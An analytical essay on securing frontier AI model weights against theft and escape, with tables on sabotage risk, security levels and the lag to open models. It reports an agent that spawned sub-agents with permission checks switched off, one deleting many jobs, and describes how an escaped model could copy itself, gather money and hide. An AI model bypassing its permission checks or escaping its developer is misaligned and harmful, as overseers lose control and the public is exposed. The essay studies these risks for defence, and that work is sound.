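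| Yearly chance of serious sabotage with today's model | Sabotage alone would stop the developer at | Limit before the tenfold improvement | Limit after it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 months | 4 months | 17 months | 13 months |
| 0.5% | 8 months | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 1.2% | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | None |

In the last row, the risk of sabotage sets the limit, so even perfect weight security would leave it at 3 months. Nobody has measured the real chance of sabotage, and a developer can't tell which row it is in by testing its network. If better review of its agents' work cut the chance of sabotage from 1.2% to 0.5%, the limit would rise to 4 months, and the risk of theft would then set it.

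## Can security rise in time, and at what cost to research?

If defences take longer to build than the model that needs them, the developer has to hold the model back or accept more risk until the defences are ready.

### Where the defences stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, the level that should stop criminal gangs and a lone insider. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. Free Press Journal (2026) quotes one person on the record, Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. She said that neither was fully at SL3, and that even SL3 is well below what it takes to stop a state like China. She may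 have been drawing on the same assessments, so her statement is weaker evidence than a separate audit would be.

Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that Protothema reports. Anthropic said countering advanced state attackers would require cooperation between government and industry as well as more investment. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

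Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its August risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the 186-page document on the security blog rud.is, the company designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. As in 2025, they are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that can combine several unknown security flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer can stop such attackers yet.

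It also gave three reasons why the gap may widen. New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more targets. Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers who use those models. And as Anthropic checks its customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The risk report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval, lists of permitted programs and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell which controls are strong. Still, the company disclosed a lot that it could have withheld, and Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst.

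In one incident in the report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither logging nor automatic monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted many jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still misses some employees and some work on sensitive clusters. RAND's scale grades defences against human attackers, so a company could reach SL4 and still have this problem.

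A rating can also go out of date while the defences stay the same. RAND defines its attackers by their staff, time and money, and AI models let a small team do more with the same resources. In July, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there into internal systems that included OpenAI's main code repository, according to a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. OpenAI says the repository does not contain model weights. The investigation also describes a break-in in late October, when the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data consisted of business contacts and basic account records.

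### What insiders have been after

On 13 October, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a former OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors charged him with planting an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he had also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was allegedly in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company.

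The reported charges in the OpenAI case don't concern weights. Neither does the case of a former Google employee whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about AI on behalf of China. An upload limit would not have stopped either man. The OpenAI case also shows how an internal assistant can help a spy, since it can find in minutes information that a person would otherwise have to ask colleagues for.

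These cases don't rule out the theft of weights by insiders. Someone who copies documents over months leaves a trail that investigators can follow, but a state's agent with access to the weights would need to succeed only once and might never be discovered. TIME's *Exclusive Report* (2025) describes research by the consultancy Gladstone AI, whose researchers say they learned that attackers had targeted a leading American company's AI data centre and stolen intellectual property. The researchers did not name the company.

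Outsiders have also used a model without permission. A few contractors who labelled data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic shut the contractors out within 90 minutes of learning about the misuse, but that it learned from an outside tip. The weakness was therefore in detection.

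### From SL3 to SL5

To meet the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029, companies at or below SL3 would have to move up at least two security levels in two to three years. In RAND's terms, they would go from resisting attackers with $1 million to resisting attackers with $1 billion.

Some of this work is quick. Anthropic set its clusters to block outgoing traffic within months, and a company can introduce two-person approval about as fast. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft around the slow parts, which a company has to plan years ahead:

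| What has to be ready | Why it takes so long |
|---|---|
| Buildings | Electromagnetic shielding and continuous walls have to be part of the construction |
| AI chips | Manufacturers settle security features years before they sell a chip |
| Trusted suppliers | The company has to assess suppliers, and their suppliers, and find alternatives for critical parts |
| Vetted staff | Interviewing and monitoring people takes a trained department that most companies lack |

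With this groundwork in place, the task force wants a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months. A company that postpones it until it needs SL5 will wait much longer. In April 2025, Edouard Harris of Gladstone told TIME that dozens of data centres might be impossible to upgrade. His report also found multi-year waiting lists for some critical parts, many of which come mostly or only from China. Companies have built a great deal since then.

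The standards are unfinished too. Thiergart and colleagues plan to add the quicker measures later, building on the Pentagon's rules for secret data in the cloud. The American government has also begun writing guidance. NIST published a draft on 27 July and accepted comments until 25 September. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares the threats to AI data centres with existing protections and looks for gaps. It starts from earlier NIST work on supercomputers, which also link thousands of processors over fast internal networks.

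The draft carries out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the draft's recommendations as basic, so they will probably help companies that have no plan more than those trying to reach SL5. But existing standards do leave a gap to fill. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveys the most widely used ones, including the NIST catalogue on which the SL5 draft builds, and examines where their assumptions fail for AI, such as assumptions about where a company can enforce a rule and what it can observe.

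### How soon the researchers may arrive

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. If OpenAI meets it and SL5 is in force at the end of 2028, the researcher will have run for nine months without that protection. If SL5 arrives at the end of 2029, the gap is 21 months. In the earlier illustration, where the chance of losing the weights doubles with every four months of progress, a developer that kept improving its models behind unchanged defences would multiply that chance by

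$$2^{9/4} \approx 4.8 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2^{21/4} \approx 38$$

over those periods. Quick measures that cut the chance tenfold would cover the shorter gap but not the longer one.

OpenAI set the target itself, and companies often miss such dates. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work, and the figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

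A share of the work is also different from a gain in speed. If the 26% had taken no time at all and the rest had gone on as before, research would have been

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. This fits the August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. A doubling matters because, if the pace of AI progress as a whole doubled, Anthropic's policy would call for roughly SL4.

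Independent evidence is scarcer and less favourable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and newer models may do better.

Even so, a result like this is no reason to delay security, because an escape requires mostly engineering and much less of the judgement these agents lacked. If models become good engineers before they become good scientists, a developer will face much of the risk of an automated researcher before it gets the full benefit.

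### What companies have given up

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a model partly to protect its weights, which it had not reported doing during the summer's pauses. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company moved the start of the model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The extra time was for better protection of the weights and for alignment work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

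Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already left teams such as reinforcement learning and inference. It built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar ones. Amodei called the setbacks "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

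He considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half the lead over a competitor three months behind. Amodei puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so six weeks is 12 to 23% of that lead. By the reasoning of the earlier racing example, the delay is justified by its effect on Chinese theft alone if it lowers the chance of that theft by at least that many percentage points. Six weeks of work might not achieve that, but the same weeks also went into alignment and into defences that help against escape, and this calculation leaves out those benefits.

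Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may work on its successors. If a new model arrives every four months, the wait takes up about 11% of the interval, but it would take up nearly half if automated research shortened the interval to one month. Older models can continue the research during the wait, so the loss of research time is smaller than these fractions.

OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, one person told Reuters. Former employees doubt that security was a high priority before then. Five people familiar with the company's practices said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and some concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI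 leaders consider it more important "to move fast than to be secure".

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. However, three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes, and that employees often changed these tools without testing the changes for security problems. Most of OpenAI's critics are anonymous and some may have grievances, but the July escapes make this criticism easier to believe. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools' security regularly.

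When security improves, researchers lose some of their access to each other's work. Anybody with access to OpenAI's main code repository could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own, which helped colleagues borrow each other's ideas. Both companies have kept a fairly open culture because it attracts researchers and leads to discoveries. The repository's size and complexity may once have put off intruders, but an AI agent can search all of it. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

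AI labour can also make security cheaper. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Claude is helping the company replace outside software with its own. The number of fixes doesn't show how many issues are left. If the search found 90% of the issues, about 2,000 would remain. And if a model writes the replacement software, the company has to check it for sabotage, which takes up some of the time the model saved.

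### What a government could supply

A company can interview a job applicant and call former employers, but it can't look the applicant up in an intelligence service's files. Thiergart and colleagues say a government could help with vetting through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal powers. They consider their five tiers of staff the best a private company can do without this help. Requiring government clearance would exclude some researchers, because clearance generally requires citizenship and AI companies hire from all over the world.

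Governments also know more about the attackers than companies do. Rosen argues that companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and from the government's specialists. A company that knows which suppliers or kinds of equipment a foreign intelligence service has compromised can replace those first, instead of having to distrust everything equally.

A security requirement that applies to every developer may be the most useful thing a government can provide. If security slows every American developer by 20%, none loses ground to another, which removes much of the reason to skimp on it. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so the argument that security lets competitors get ahead would still apply to them.

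In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation to slow it. Companies would have to assess security, alignment and monitoring risks before training a new leading model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step if they judged the risk unacceptable. An outside authority would then enforce something close to a capability limit, whereas each company now sets its own limit and can change it.

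### How long a stolen copy stays special

This expense is easier to justify if stolen weights stay valuable for a long time. They lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally capable open model. Opinions on how long that takes vary widely. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is for Chinese models, which include many of the leading open ones, while according to rud.is, the open model GLM 5.3 is already as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. This section uses four months as a working figure.

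In the earlier racing example, the rival could build an automated researcher in 12 months or steal the leader's at once. Now it can also wait four months for an open one:

| | Leader needs | Rival needs at least | Spare months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra security, no theft | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| No extra security, immediate theft | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Perfect security, research 20% slower | 10 | 14 | 4 |
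| Perfect security, research at half speed | 16 | 14 | −2 |

The leader now loses 4 spare months if theft occurs, down from 12. A 20% slowdown still uses up 2 months, so it is worth accepting only if the chance of theft is above 50%, compared with 17% before. Halving the speed of research is never worth it, because the leader would finish after the rival even without a theft.

The four months also change what an upload limit has to achieve. It needs to delay a thief only until an open model catches up, about 122 days. For a terabyte of weights, the cap can then be

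$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB}}{122\ \text{days}} \approx 8.2\ \text{GB a day}$$

or about 0.5 GB a day if the thief can compress the weights 16-fold. Similarly, a spy agency that copies an encrypted backup today and breaks the encryption in three years will get a very old model.

Theft may matter more than the four-month lag suggests, for three reasons. The lag is measured from a model's release to the release of an open equivalent, but a company may use the model internally for months first. If it does so for three months, a thief who takes the model at the start has seven months before an open equivalent appears. Four months will also matter more as research speeds up, since at twice today's pace they would bring as much progress as eight months do now. And a state could do a good deal of hacking with a stolen model in four months.

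Escape differs from theft because the danger comes from what the copy itself does. A stolen model gives somebody an ability early, so the theft matters less once an open model gives everyone the same ability. An escaped model goes on pursuing its aims whether or not a similar model is available to download, and it can use the first four months to make more copies, find money and hide. Open models still reduce the harm somewhat, because defenders can use them and because one more uncontrolled copy adds less danger if many people are already running equally capable models without safeguards. But an escaped copy comes from a model that has already got past its developer's controls, which is not true of most open models.

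Suppose either kind of copy could do harm at a steady rate for two years. With theft, the extra harm ends after 4 of the 24 months. With escape, it falls by half after four months, which leaves the equivalent of

$$4 + 20 \times 0.5 = 14\ \text{months}$$

of full harm. Open models have then cut the harm from theft by a factor of six and the harm from escape by a factor of only 1.7. A developer that states its tolerance as expected harm can accept correspondingly higher chances of each. If those chances double every four months, the theft limit rises by $4 \times \log_2 6 \approx 10$ months of progress and the escape limit by about 3. The halving is a guess, and a smaller drop would widen the difference. A short lag therefore weakens the case for measures that stop only human thieves, such as vetting engineers, much more than the case for upload limits and signed code, which also hold back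 a model.
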